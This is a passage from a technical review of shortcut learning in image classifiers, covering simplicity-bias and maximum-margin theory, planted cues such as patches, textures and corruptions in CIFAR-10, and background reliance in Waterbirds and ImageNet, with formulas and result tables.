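Shah and colleagues prove that simplicity bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, one coordinate equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Another coordinate, a 3-slab feature, is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The remaining coordinates are noise.

The proof tracks an example's margin, $y f(x)$, which is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the output moves further in the right direction. Training minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

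The weights start very small. In each hidden unit, all examples push the weight on the linear coordinate in the same direction. On the slab coordinate, the examples with +1 and those with −1 push in opposite directions and nearly cancel. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, every example has a margin of about $\eta t/4$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the margin approaches 1 after 40 steps. By then almost no loss is left to drive further learning, and the slab weight has hardly moved. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the slab weight, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

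The theorem covers only these early steps, but the linear feature may have advantages beyond being learned early. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues first trained a network to use 7-slab features and then added a linear feature to the data. With further training, the network began to use the linear feature as well. When they instead started from weights at most halfway from random weights to the trained network's, the network learned to use only the linear feature.

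In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a longer stretch of training. Every coordinate in their data is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these coordinates predicts the label on its own. The third coordinate is the cue, which disagrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. They train both layers of the network with SGD on the logistic loss, using new examples in every batch.

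After a few steps, the cue's weight in each hidden unit starts to grow exponentially. The XOR signal can grow too, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The cue's growth later slows down, following approximately

$$w_{cue}^{(t+1)} - w_{cue}^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_{cue}^{(t)} \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the average size of the margins that the cue produces. The fraction is the network's confidence in the cue, and $1-\lambda$ is how often the cue is right. The cue's weight grows as long as the confidence is lower than that. If $\lambda = 0.1$, growth stops at 90% confidence, where $\gamma = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

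Meanwhile, the cue suppresses the XOR signal, because bias-aligned examples now have large margins and therefore very small gradients under the logistic loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar's bound on the signal's growth contains the factor $e^{-\gamma}$, which is only about 0.05 when $\gamma = 3$. Accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones, even after the network has seen enough examples to have learned XOR without the cue.

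The proof requires an almost perfect cue, with $\lambda$ shrinking towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. If $\lambda$ stays constant, conflicting examples continue to produce large gradients. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough $\lambda$, several hidden units learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps. Others continued to encode the cue, so separate units represented the two features.

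LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for how long the signal takes to overtake the cue in a simplified model with one hidden unit. If the signal starts at 0.01 and the cue at its equilibrium, the formula gives about $13/\eta$ steps when 10% of the examples conflict, and about $59/\eta$ when 1% do. This time grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Dominoes have no conflicting training images, so this mechanism would not make a network switch to the photograph, although real photographs are far more complicated than XOR.

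### The maximum-margin explanation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. They blame cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which for two classes is the logistic loss. If a linear model can separate the training examples, gradient descent on this loss moves the model towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

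In their synthetic data, one input always equals the label $y$. Another equals $10z$, where the cue $z$ matches the label 90% of the time, and about 300 more are noise. The first two inputs are both linear features, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition. But the cue input is ten times larger, so a margin of 1 requires a weight of only 0.1 on it (0.01 when squared), compared with a weight of 1 on the input that always matches the label.

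The cue predicts the wrong class for the conflicting examples, but the model can memorise these from their noise. Suppose one of 1,000 training examples conflicts. In a rough calculation, a weight of 0.145 on the cue plus small weights that match this example's noise give every example a margin of about 1 or more. The squared weights add up to about 0.04, compared with 1 for the perfect feature alone. Without the noise inputs, this one example would make the maximum-margin model use only the perfect feature.

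Puli and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 examples, about 100 of them conflicting. It classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the cue was wrong 90% of the time. Even training for 50,000 epochs did not bring its test accuracy above chance. They prove that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature if conflicting examples are rare enough, the cue's values are large enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

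Puli and colleagues propose losses that penalise margins above a target, so that all examples end up with similar margins. The simplest adds a multiple of $f(x)^2$ to the usual loss. A model that relies on the cue gives larger margins to aligned examples than to conflicting ones, and the penalty discourages this difference. Four such losses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, and on CelebA from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs. Puli and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings, but the gains remained when they chose settings without those labels. The results show that the loss function matters in deep networks, but the proof that links shortcuts to maximum margins covers only linear models.

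### Whether the two explanations conflict

The two accounts seem to disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias produces classifiers with small margins, because a boundary that used every feature would lie further from the examples. Puli and colleagues blame the pursuit of large margins. The theorems, however, describe different data and different stages of training:

| | Slab theorem (2020) | XOR theorem (2026) | Margin theorem (2023) |
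|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Linear | Linear | Linear, with large values |
| Core feature | 3-slab | XOR | Linear, with small values |
| Conflicting training examples | None | Share shrinks towards zero | Few, but at least one |
| Model | One hidden layer | One hidden layer | Linear |
| Stage of training | First steps | Until XOR alone would be learned | Limit of long training |

A linear model cannot use the slab feature, so its maximum-margin solution would not rely on it. In a network with hidden layers, the solution with the smallest weights is not necessarily the one whose boundary lies furthest from the examples. Training can therefore favor small weights and still produce small margins in Shah and colleagues' sense.

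Neither explanation fully accounts for both cases. Counting linear pieces cannot predict which of Puli and colleagues' two features a model will prefer, because each feature needs only one piece. Their theorem does not apply to dominoes, where the digit and photograph agree on the label in every training image. Their remedy would probably not help there, because a rule that uses only the digit can give every image the same margin.

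A preference for small weights could still play a part in the dominoes result. If two linear features each predict the label perfectly, and one has values ten times as large as the other, the maximum-margin solution gets about 99% of its margin from the larger feature, ignoring noise. Bright digits on a black background may have a similar advantage over photographs, in addition to being simpler. The dominoes experiment does not separate the effect of larger values from the effect of simplicity.

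The explanations differ more clearly when some training examples conflict with the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network gets new examples in every batch, so it cannot lower its loss by memorising old ones, and in simulations it learns the core feature when enough examples conflict with the cue. Puli and colleagues' model trains on the same examples repeatedly, so it can memorise the conflicting ones and may never come to rely mainly on the core feature. Most image classifiers also train repeatedly on a fixed set of images, so memorisation is a plausible reason that shortcuts persist.

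### How far "extreme" simplicity bias extends

The dominoes dataset is still in use, and *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) describes it as the standard test of simplicity bias. Newer experiments have reproduced the result with ordinary training and have also shown ways to change it.

One such change is to the activation function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses collages of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with ten classes. A network with the common activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. Activation functions optimised for the photographs made the network rely more on the photographs, which shows that simplicity bias is not an inevitable effect of SGD. Shah and colleagues had found that switching between standard activation functions had no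 effect on synthetic data, so the function may have to be tailored to the harder feature.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, changes the training procedure rather than the architecture. After training a network on dominoes, Yunis finds the directions in which each layer's weight matrix is strongest, on the assumption that these encode the features the network relies on most. Yunis then trains a new network from scratch with those directions blocked, and repeats the process. Later networks extract more information from the photographs, and the method does not require anyone to identify the digit as the cue. It did not work on larger image classifiers.

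The strength of the bias also varies between architectures. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), vision transformers showed a stronger simplicity bias than ResNets. On a set of wildlife photographs, strengthening the bias improved the ResNets' out-of-distribution accuracy, while the vision transformer did better with a weaker bias.

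## Patches, textures and corruptions planted in CIFAR-10

In the dominoes training images, the digit always indicates the correct class. Other experiments plant a cue that either indicates the wrong class in some images or is missing from most of them. A cue's reliability is how often it agrees with the label when it is present, and its prevalence is the share of images that contain it.

### Ten colours and ten corruptions

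Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, varied how reliably a cue predicted the label. Their version of Colored MNIST assigns each of the ten digits its own colour. Most training images have their digit's colour, and the rest have one of the other nine. The labels always give the true digit, so a classifier that recognised shapes perfectly would not need colour.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 follows the same plan, pairing each object class with one of ten kinds of image damage, such as snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. If fog is paired with birds, for example, a foggy airplane is a bias-conflicting image. A second version, which uses mostly noise and blur, gave similar results.

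Nam and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on the digits and a ResNet-20 on the photographs, both with Adam. Every combination of class and cue appears equally often in their test sets, so the table shows cue-randomised accuracy. The "two networks" columns show the results of their remedy.

| Bias-conflicting training images | Digits, ordinary training | Digits, two networks | Photographs, ordinary training | Photographs, two networks |
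|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

When the cue was unrelated to the label in training, the same networks scored 96.4% on the digits and 80.0% on the photographs. Training with a cue that was wrong in 5% of images therefore lowered the ResNet-20's accuracy by about 35 points, even though 2,500 training photographs contradicted the cue. The share and the number of conflicting images changed together, so their effects can't be separated in this experiment.

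On bias-conflicting test images alone, the ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 39.4% when 5% of the training images were bias-conflicting to 10.5% when 0.5% were. Random guessing would score 10% on these test images and a network that always followed the corruption would score 0%, so even the most biased ResNet-20 did not classify by the corruption alone.

In the photographs, too, the cue was a better guide for the network than the object itself. The corruption matched the label in at least 95% of training images, while the ResNet-20 recognised only 80% of new objects without it. This resembles the two-colour dataset, except that the core feature is less reliable here because the network is limited at recognising objects, not because labels were flipped. In the digits, colour had no such advantage over shape. With 5% conflicting images, colour matched the label 95% of the time and the network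 could classify 96.4% of new digits by shape, yet its accuracy still fell by 19 points.

### Swapping the cue and the target

The same images can also be used for the reverse task. Nam and colleagues trained networks to identify the colour, with the digit as the cue, and the corruption, with the object as the cue. In each case, 99% of the training images were bias-aligned.

| Target | Cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy with cue and label unrelated in training |
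|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The cue is equally reliable in both directions but does serious harm in only one, so reliability alone doesn't determine whether a network adopts a cue. The cue must also be easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues call a harmful cue "malignant" and a harmless one "benign". They judge ease mainly by which feature the network learns, which would be circular without other evidence. The last column supports their interpretation, because networks trained without a misleading cue also learned colours and corruptions more easily than digits and objects.

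They also tried to vary the ease of the cue directly. Raising the severity of the corruptions over four levels lowered cue-randomised accuracy on the photographs from 35.4% to 22.7%, again with 99% of images aligned. But severe corruption makes the cue more obvious and also hides the object, and either effect could explain the drop. For the digits, they varied how much each colour fluctuates from image to image, which leaves the shape intact. Accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0% across a tenfold change in this fluctuation, probably because the network could easily tell the colours apart at every setting.

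### Training a second network on the first one's failures

During training with a malignant cue, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell only once the loss on aligned images was low. With a benign cue, the two losses followed almost the same curve. Nam and colleagues used this difference to find the conflicting images without being told what the cue was.

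Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time. The first should rely on the cue as much as possible, so it uses a loss that favours images it already classifies well. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell_{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Nam and colleagues set $q = 0.7$, so an image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. Early in training, the images with high $p$ are mostly bias-aligned, so the first network relies more and more on the cue.

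The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy but gives each image a weight based on both networks' losses, $L_1$ and $L_2$:

$$W = \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2}$$

If the first network has a loss of 0.01 on a bias-aligned image and the second has a loss of 0.5, the image gets a weight of about 0.02. A conflicting image with losses of 4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.8, so it counts about 40 times as much.

The method raised accuracy at every level of bias in the table. On these digits and photographs it also beat the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, which requires a cue label for every training image. With 5% conflicting photographs, it scored 60.0% and worst-group training scored 53.2%. The improvement depends on the special loss, because when the first network used ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the digits with 1% conflicting images was 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. An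 ordinary network learns part of the core feature as well as the cue, so its mistakes don't reliably show which images conflict with the cue.

The remedy depends on the network learning the cue before the object, and someone has to judge whether that is true of a given dataset. If the object were easier to learn, the first network would learn it, and the second would concentrate on the remaining images, such as unusual or mislabelled ones. The method also needs some conflicting images, which dominoes lack. When such images are scarce, it recovers only part of the loss, since 31.7% is still far below the 80.0% that the ResNet-20 reached without a misleading cue.

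### A patch on some of the dogs

A cue can also be perfectly reliable but missing from many images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a small convolutional network on the dog, ship and automobile classes of CIFAR-10. They put a coloured square in the lower-right corner of some of the dog images and repeated the training with 17 different proportions of patched dogs, between 0% and 100%. They then tested each network on dogs without the patch and ships with it.

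As the patch became more common, the network quickly began to label patched ships as dogs. It kept recognising unpatched dogs until the patch was extremely common. Bacha and George report the accuracies as curves, without exact values.

A short calculation suggests why the order is like this. Each class has the same number of training images, and a share $f$ of the dogs have the patch. Every patched training image is a dog, however small $f$ is. Among unpatched images, the share of dogs is

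$$\frac{1-f}{3-f}$$

which is 33% with no patches, 20% when half the dogs have one, and 2.4% when 95% do. The presence of the patch is conclusive evidence from the start, whereas its absence becomes strong evidence against "dog" only near the end. A test with unpatched dogs alone would therefore miss the shortcut over much of the range.

Bacha and George also checked that the patch caused the errors. For each misclassified ship, they found the training images that had pushed the network hardest towards the wrong answer, then the pixels that mattered most in those images. The share of these pixels inside the patch rose as the patch became more common. In a related experiment, a ResNet-18 pretrained on other photographs learned to associate a red square with sheep, and it often labelled sheep without the square as cows. A standard heat map of one such test image highlighted the sheep, but it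 could not have revealed the square, which was only in the training images.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a single network design, but *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) compared several, using a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels whose position depended on the class. All of them classified images almost perfectly with the patch and much worse without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, fully connected networks lost more, and vision transformers with positional encodings lost the most. The abstract describes transformers *without* these encodings as the worst, but the results and conclusion both report the opposite. Positional encodings give a transformer the location of each part of the image, which makes a cue based on location easy to use. The ranking might differ for cues based on colour, which can be just as damaging. In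 *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), a dot whose colour indicated the class lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 75% to 28.5%.

Experimenters sometimes choose the cue so that the network will rely on it. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) adds a faint 4-by-4 marker to automobiles and trains a ResNet-18. In trial runs, the marker's brightness had to raise the network's sensitivity to the marker by at least 0.30 on average. This requirement is reasonable for an experiment about correcting shortcuts, which needs a shortcut to correct, but the experiment does not show how often an arbitrary faint mark would become one.

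### A pattern in three images out of 50,000

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how rare a perfectly reliable cue can be and still be learned. They added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of a single class, such as airplanes, without changing the labels. The patterns were either small shapes or random noise over the whole image. They then trained a ResNet-20 on the modified dataset.

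A cue this rare may shift a network's probabilities without changing its answers, so Yang and colleagues measured the shift with a "spurious score". Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

They set $\epsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10. If the pattern raises the probability of "airplane" for a picture of a ship from 2% to 15%, the picture counts towards the score even if the network still answers "ship". A high score therefore doesn't imply a high error rate.

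Adding the strongest noise pattern to just three training images raised the score significantly. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, for both target classes tested on each. On CIFAR-10, three images are 0.006% of the training set.

Ordinary test accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, so it could not be used to detect the shortcut. Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. Even networks that had never seen the pattern were less accurate on these images, since strong noise makes any picture harder to recognise. Accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 patterned training images, well above the number at which the score first rose.

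The result for three images applies to strong noise that covers the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the size of a pattern's pixel changes had a correlation of 0.98 with its average spurious score. ResNets hardly learned even the strongest of the small patterns when fewer than 100 images carried it, although fully connected networks did learn it on simpler images. A small patch probably needs to be much more common than this before a ResNet learns it.

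Yang and colleagues explain the sensitivity to rare cues with a linear model trained on squared error. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images with the pattern, $s$ the pattern's size, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the other images in the same direction, and $\lambda$ the penalty on squared weights. When the pattern is rare, solving their equations gives approximately

$$\Delta \approx r \cdot \frac{\rho}{\rho + (\sigma^2 + \lambda)/s^2}$$

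Here $\Delta$ is the change in the model's output when the pattern appears, and $r$ is the gap between the output and the label when the model uses only the core feature. If $s^2$ is 1,000 times $\sigma^2$ and there is no penalty, $\Delta$ reaches half its maximum when only 0.1% of images have the pattern. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition, although the change is steep rather than sudden. The pattern hardly varies in ordinary images, so the model can put weight on it while barely affecting its other predictions.

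In the formula, a larger $\lambda$ or added input noise makes the fraction smaller, so either might serve as a remedy. In real networks, moderate weight decay or noise lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed the effect completely.

When Yang and colleagues deleted the patterned images after 70 epochs of training and continued for 70 more, the scores stayed about the same. One likely reason is that none of the remaining images contained the pattern, so none conflicted with what the network had learned about it.

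Rare cues can also affect classifiers trained on unaltered photographs. Yang and colleagues removed all pictures with a given setting, such as autumn, from the training data, then put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten pictures made a ResNet-50 assign significantly more of the other objects in that setting to that class.

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-image test on CIFAR-10 since. Newer patch experiments mostly use cues that appear in far more images. In Bacha and George's experiments, for example, even a patch on 5% of the dogs appears in 250 images. The finding that a ResNet can pick up strong noise from three images therefore rests on one set of experiments, with five training runs for each setting.

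### Textures that match the class more or less often

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, returned to cues that appear in every image and tested a much wider range of reliability. They assigned a texture to each CIFAR-10 class, then overlaid each photograph with its own class's texture with probability $p$ and with another class's texture otherwise.

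At $p = 0.1$ the texture contains no information about the class. The information rises slowly at first, to 0.74 bits at $p = 0.5$ and 1.72 bits at $p = 0.75$, and then nearly doubles to 3.32 bits at $p = 1$, where the texture identifies the class completely.

Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of seven fixed representations of the images (raw pixels and the features of six pretrained networks). They also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 in full, then continued training both networks on images with a highly predictive texture. The table gives average accuracy on test images whose texture and object conflict.

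| Texture matches the class | Linear classifiers | Full networks | Full networks, one more epoch on cue-rich images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no information) | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100%, degraded images | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the linear classifiers' accuracy loss came as the texture went from matching the label 75% of the time to 100%, so a minority of conflicting training images protected them fairly well. The full networks were more vulnerable. When the texture was right only 75% of the time, they followed it on 74.7% of the conflicting test images. A weaker overlay reduced the problem but didn't change the order of the results. At less than half the standard strength, the linear classifiers' accuracy fell from 70.4% with an uninformative texture to 28.2%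 with a perfectly predictive one.

The networks here had learned much less about objects than the ResNet-20 tested on Corrupted CIFAR-10. They scored only 30.5% even when the texture was useless, while the ResNet-20 scored 80.0% when trained on unrelated corruptions. They therefore had little besides the texture to rely on, even when it was unreliable. This helps explain why these figures are much worse than the ResNet-20's 39.4% on conflicting images after training with a 95% reliable cue. A reliability threshold measured in one experiment therefore can't be applied to another with a different cue, network or length of training.

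### Poor images and clean starts

Blurring or otherwise degrading the training images does not necessarily discourage a network from using fine texture. When Park and colleagues degraded the images but kept the texture perfectly predictive, the linear classifiers did even worse on conflicting images than those trained on undegraded ones. With the texture removed at test time, they scored 12.9%, against 35.6% without the degradation. The degraded images still contained the shortcut but showed less of the object.

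Low accuracy in general does not explain this. Two classifiers, one trained on degraded images and the other at $p = 0.5$, used features from the same vision transformer. They scored 89.1% and 89.4% respectively when texture and object agreed, but 3.7% and 72.5% when texture and object disagreed.

"Early" in the paper's title refers to the idea that a cue does the most harm if it predicts well while the network is forming its decision rule. The experiments with linear classifiers do not test this, because the cue was equally reliable throughout. Continued training of the full networks is a better test. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of starting with an uninformative texture almost disappeared within one epoch, as the networks that had done so went from following the texture on 6.8% of conflicting images to 82.7%. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture on all conflicting images.

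The advantage of a cleaner start lasted longer when the core feature was easier to learn. Park and colleagues ran a similar experiment with textured handwritten digits and a very small convolutional network. After one epoch on cue-rich images, a network that had started at $p = 0.25$ still classified 63.3% of conflicting digits correctly, compared with 12.5% for one that had started at $p = 0.75$. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 1.7% and 0.2%. The digit network may have kept its advantage because it had already learned to read digits well, so the texture could improve its accuracy less. The CIFAR-10 networks still made many errors at that point, and following the texture would have removed nearly all of them on the new training images.

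## Backgrounds and surface statistics in natural photographs

Experimenters added the patches, corruptions and textures to CIFAR-10, but photographs also contain natural cues, such as the scene behind an object or the fine detail of the image. Networks rely on these cues too, but how much is harder to measure because changing a real background usually also changes other things in the picture.

### Birds on the wrong background

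The background cue in Waterbirds is partly natural and partly planted, because the birds and scenes come from real photographs but Sagawa and colleagues chose how to combine them. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, which is an ocean or lake for waterbirds and a forest for landbirds.

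| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The 240 bias-conflicting images make up 5% of the training set. Because there are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, a land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of training images with a land background, while waterbirds appear in 85.2% of those with a water background. A network that relies on the background is therefore most likely to misclassify waterbirds on land.

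The fully trained ERM network scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. A much stronger penalty on the weights kept the network from memorising the exceptions, and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while the average was still 95.7%.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds is usually weighted by group size, so misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land would lower it by only half a percentage point. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

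Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies between studies that use ordinary training. Puli and colleagues reported 70.8%, about 11 points more than Sagawa and colleagues. Differences this large matter when researchers use the dataset to compare optimisers such as SGD and Adam.

### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

In ImageNet, the link between object and background arose without an experimenter adding it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much networks depend on this link. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, so random guessing would score 11%. They used software to separate each object from its background, then trained one ResNet-50 on about 45,000 unaltered photographs and another on about four times as many.

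| Test images | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Object on a black background | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Background alone | 40.5% | 43.6% |

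Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy even when the background suits the object, partly because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare random backgrounds with pasted backgrounds from the object's own class, rather than with the original photographs. By this measure, random backgrounds lowered the first network's accuracy by 20 points and the second's by 14.

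Both networks did better with a black background than with a random one, although they had not trained on black backgrounds. The random backgrounds must therefore have done more than remove useful information, and probably contained cues for other classes. Still, accuracy stayed far above chance when every background came from a wrong class. These networks relied on the object much more than the ERM networks trained on Colored MNIST relied on digit shape.

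The background-only score may be slightly inflated. Xiao and colleagues covered each object with a repeated strip of its surroundings, which can leave traces of the object's size. A network trained on objects against a black background still scored 22.6% on these images, though it could not have learned anything about natural backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the first network needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. They counted the images that it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background. The estimate is probably too high, since pasting the object onto a new background caused some of those errors by itself. In a worst-case test, the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made a network predict the background's class.

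More accurate networks generally lost less accuracy when the background changed, although they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost between 6 and 14 points with a random background. Years of competition for higher ImageNet scores therefore don't seem to have made networks more vulnerable to misleading backgrounds, although a simple reading of Goodhart's law might predict that they would.

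Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on ImageNet's fine-grained classes. They ranked pairs of classes by similarity, based on the weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar backgrounds. The decline was steady, so the result of a test with only "matching" and "wrong" backgrounds depends on which wrong backgrounds the experimenter picks. A minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, had the opposite effect.

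### Background swapping as a remedy

Training on swapped backgrounds is the obvious remedy. When Xiao and colleagues trained on images with random backgrounds, accuracy on such images rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of that loss probably comes from pasting objects onto new backgrounds, because a network trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class scored only 75.0% on the originals. Removing the link between background and label lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

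*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates the procedure for datasets without object outlines. One person spent a little over four hours marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 Waterbirds images. A small network learned from these labels to find the bird in the other training images, and a second network filled the hole that each bird left in its background. The classifier then trained on birds that had been resized, moved, rotated and pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

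Roder and Schweighofer used the new images only for training and tested on the ordinary Waterbirds test set. In a second version of the experiment, they left out all 240 bias-conflicting training images, so the background predicted the label perfectly, as the digit does in dominoes.

| Training images | Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | Ordinary | 74.9% | 93.6% |
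| All four groups | Swapped backgrounds | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Bias-aligned groups only | Ordinary | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Bias-aligned groups only | Swapped backgrounds | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Half of the test images are bias-conflicting and overall accuracy counts every image equally, so a rule that used only the background would score 50% overall and 0% in the worst group. The ordinary network did better than that even without any conflicting training images, whereas the dominoes networks relied entirely on the digit. One likely reason is that this ResNet-50 had already trained on other photographs and could recognise bird features before training on Waterbirds.

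Most other remedies also failed when the conflicting images were left out. With the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy in the worst group fell from 82.2% to 27.6% because two of the four groups were now empty. Background swapping still worked because it creates the missing combinations.

The gains were less consistent on other datasets. On Spawrious, which contains generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% in one version of the task. It made no difference in another version, where ordinary training already reached 89.1%. On generated pictures of four kinds of vehicle, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

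The method requires someone to know that the background is the problem, and it cannot remove a cue on the object, such as the colour of a digit. It also depends on the kind of errors the bird detector makes, since including some background with the bird did little harm but cutting off parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply. Roder and Schweighofer chose the settings for all methods partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so the comparison uses some information about the cue that a developer might not have.

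### Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10

A cue can also be spread over the whole picture. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, changed the statistics of images while keeping the objects recognisable to people. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high-frequency waves describe sharp edges and fine texture.

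Their first filter keeps only the low frequencies:

$$x_{low} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M_r \circ \mathcal{F}(x)\right)$$

The mask $M_r$ is 1 for frequencies within distance $r$ of zero and 0 for all others, and $\circ$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. With $r = 11$, the value for CIFAR-10, the filter keeps about 37% of the frequencies. A second filter deletes each frequency with 10% probability, using the same random choices for every image.

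Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all of them. The table gives the accuracies.

| Training images | Original test images | Low frequencies only | Random frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low frequencies only | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Random frequencies removed | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

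The ordinary network lost 18 points when the fine detail disappeared. The network trained with random frequencies removed had the largest gap, 28 points. A 92-layer ResNet gave similar results, so extra depth hardly helped.

The second row shows that the low frequencies contain almost all the information the task requires, since a network trained on them alone recognised 92.9% of new filtered images. The ordinary network could have learned to classify images without fine detail, but its training data did not require it to.

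Jo and Bengio repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs of house numbers. They used a much stricter low-frequency filter, which kept about 6% of the frequencies, but the ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 91.7%. The broad strokes of a digit probably survive blurring better than the features that separate a cat from a dog.

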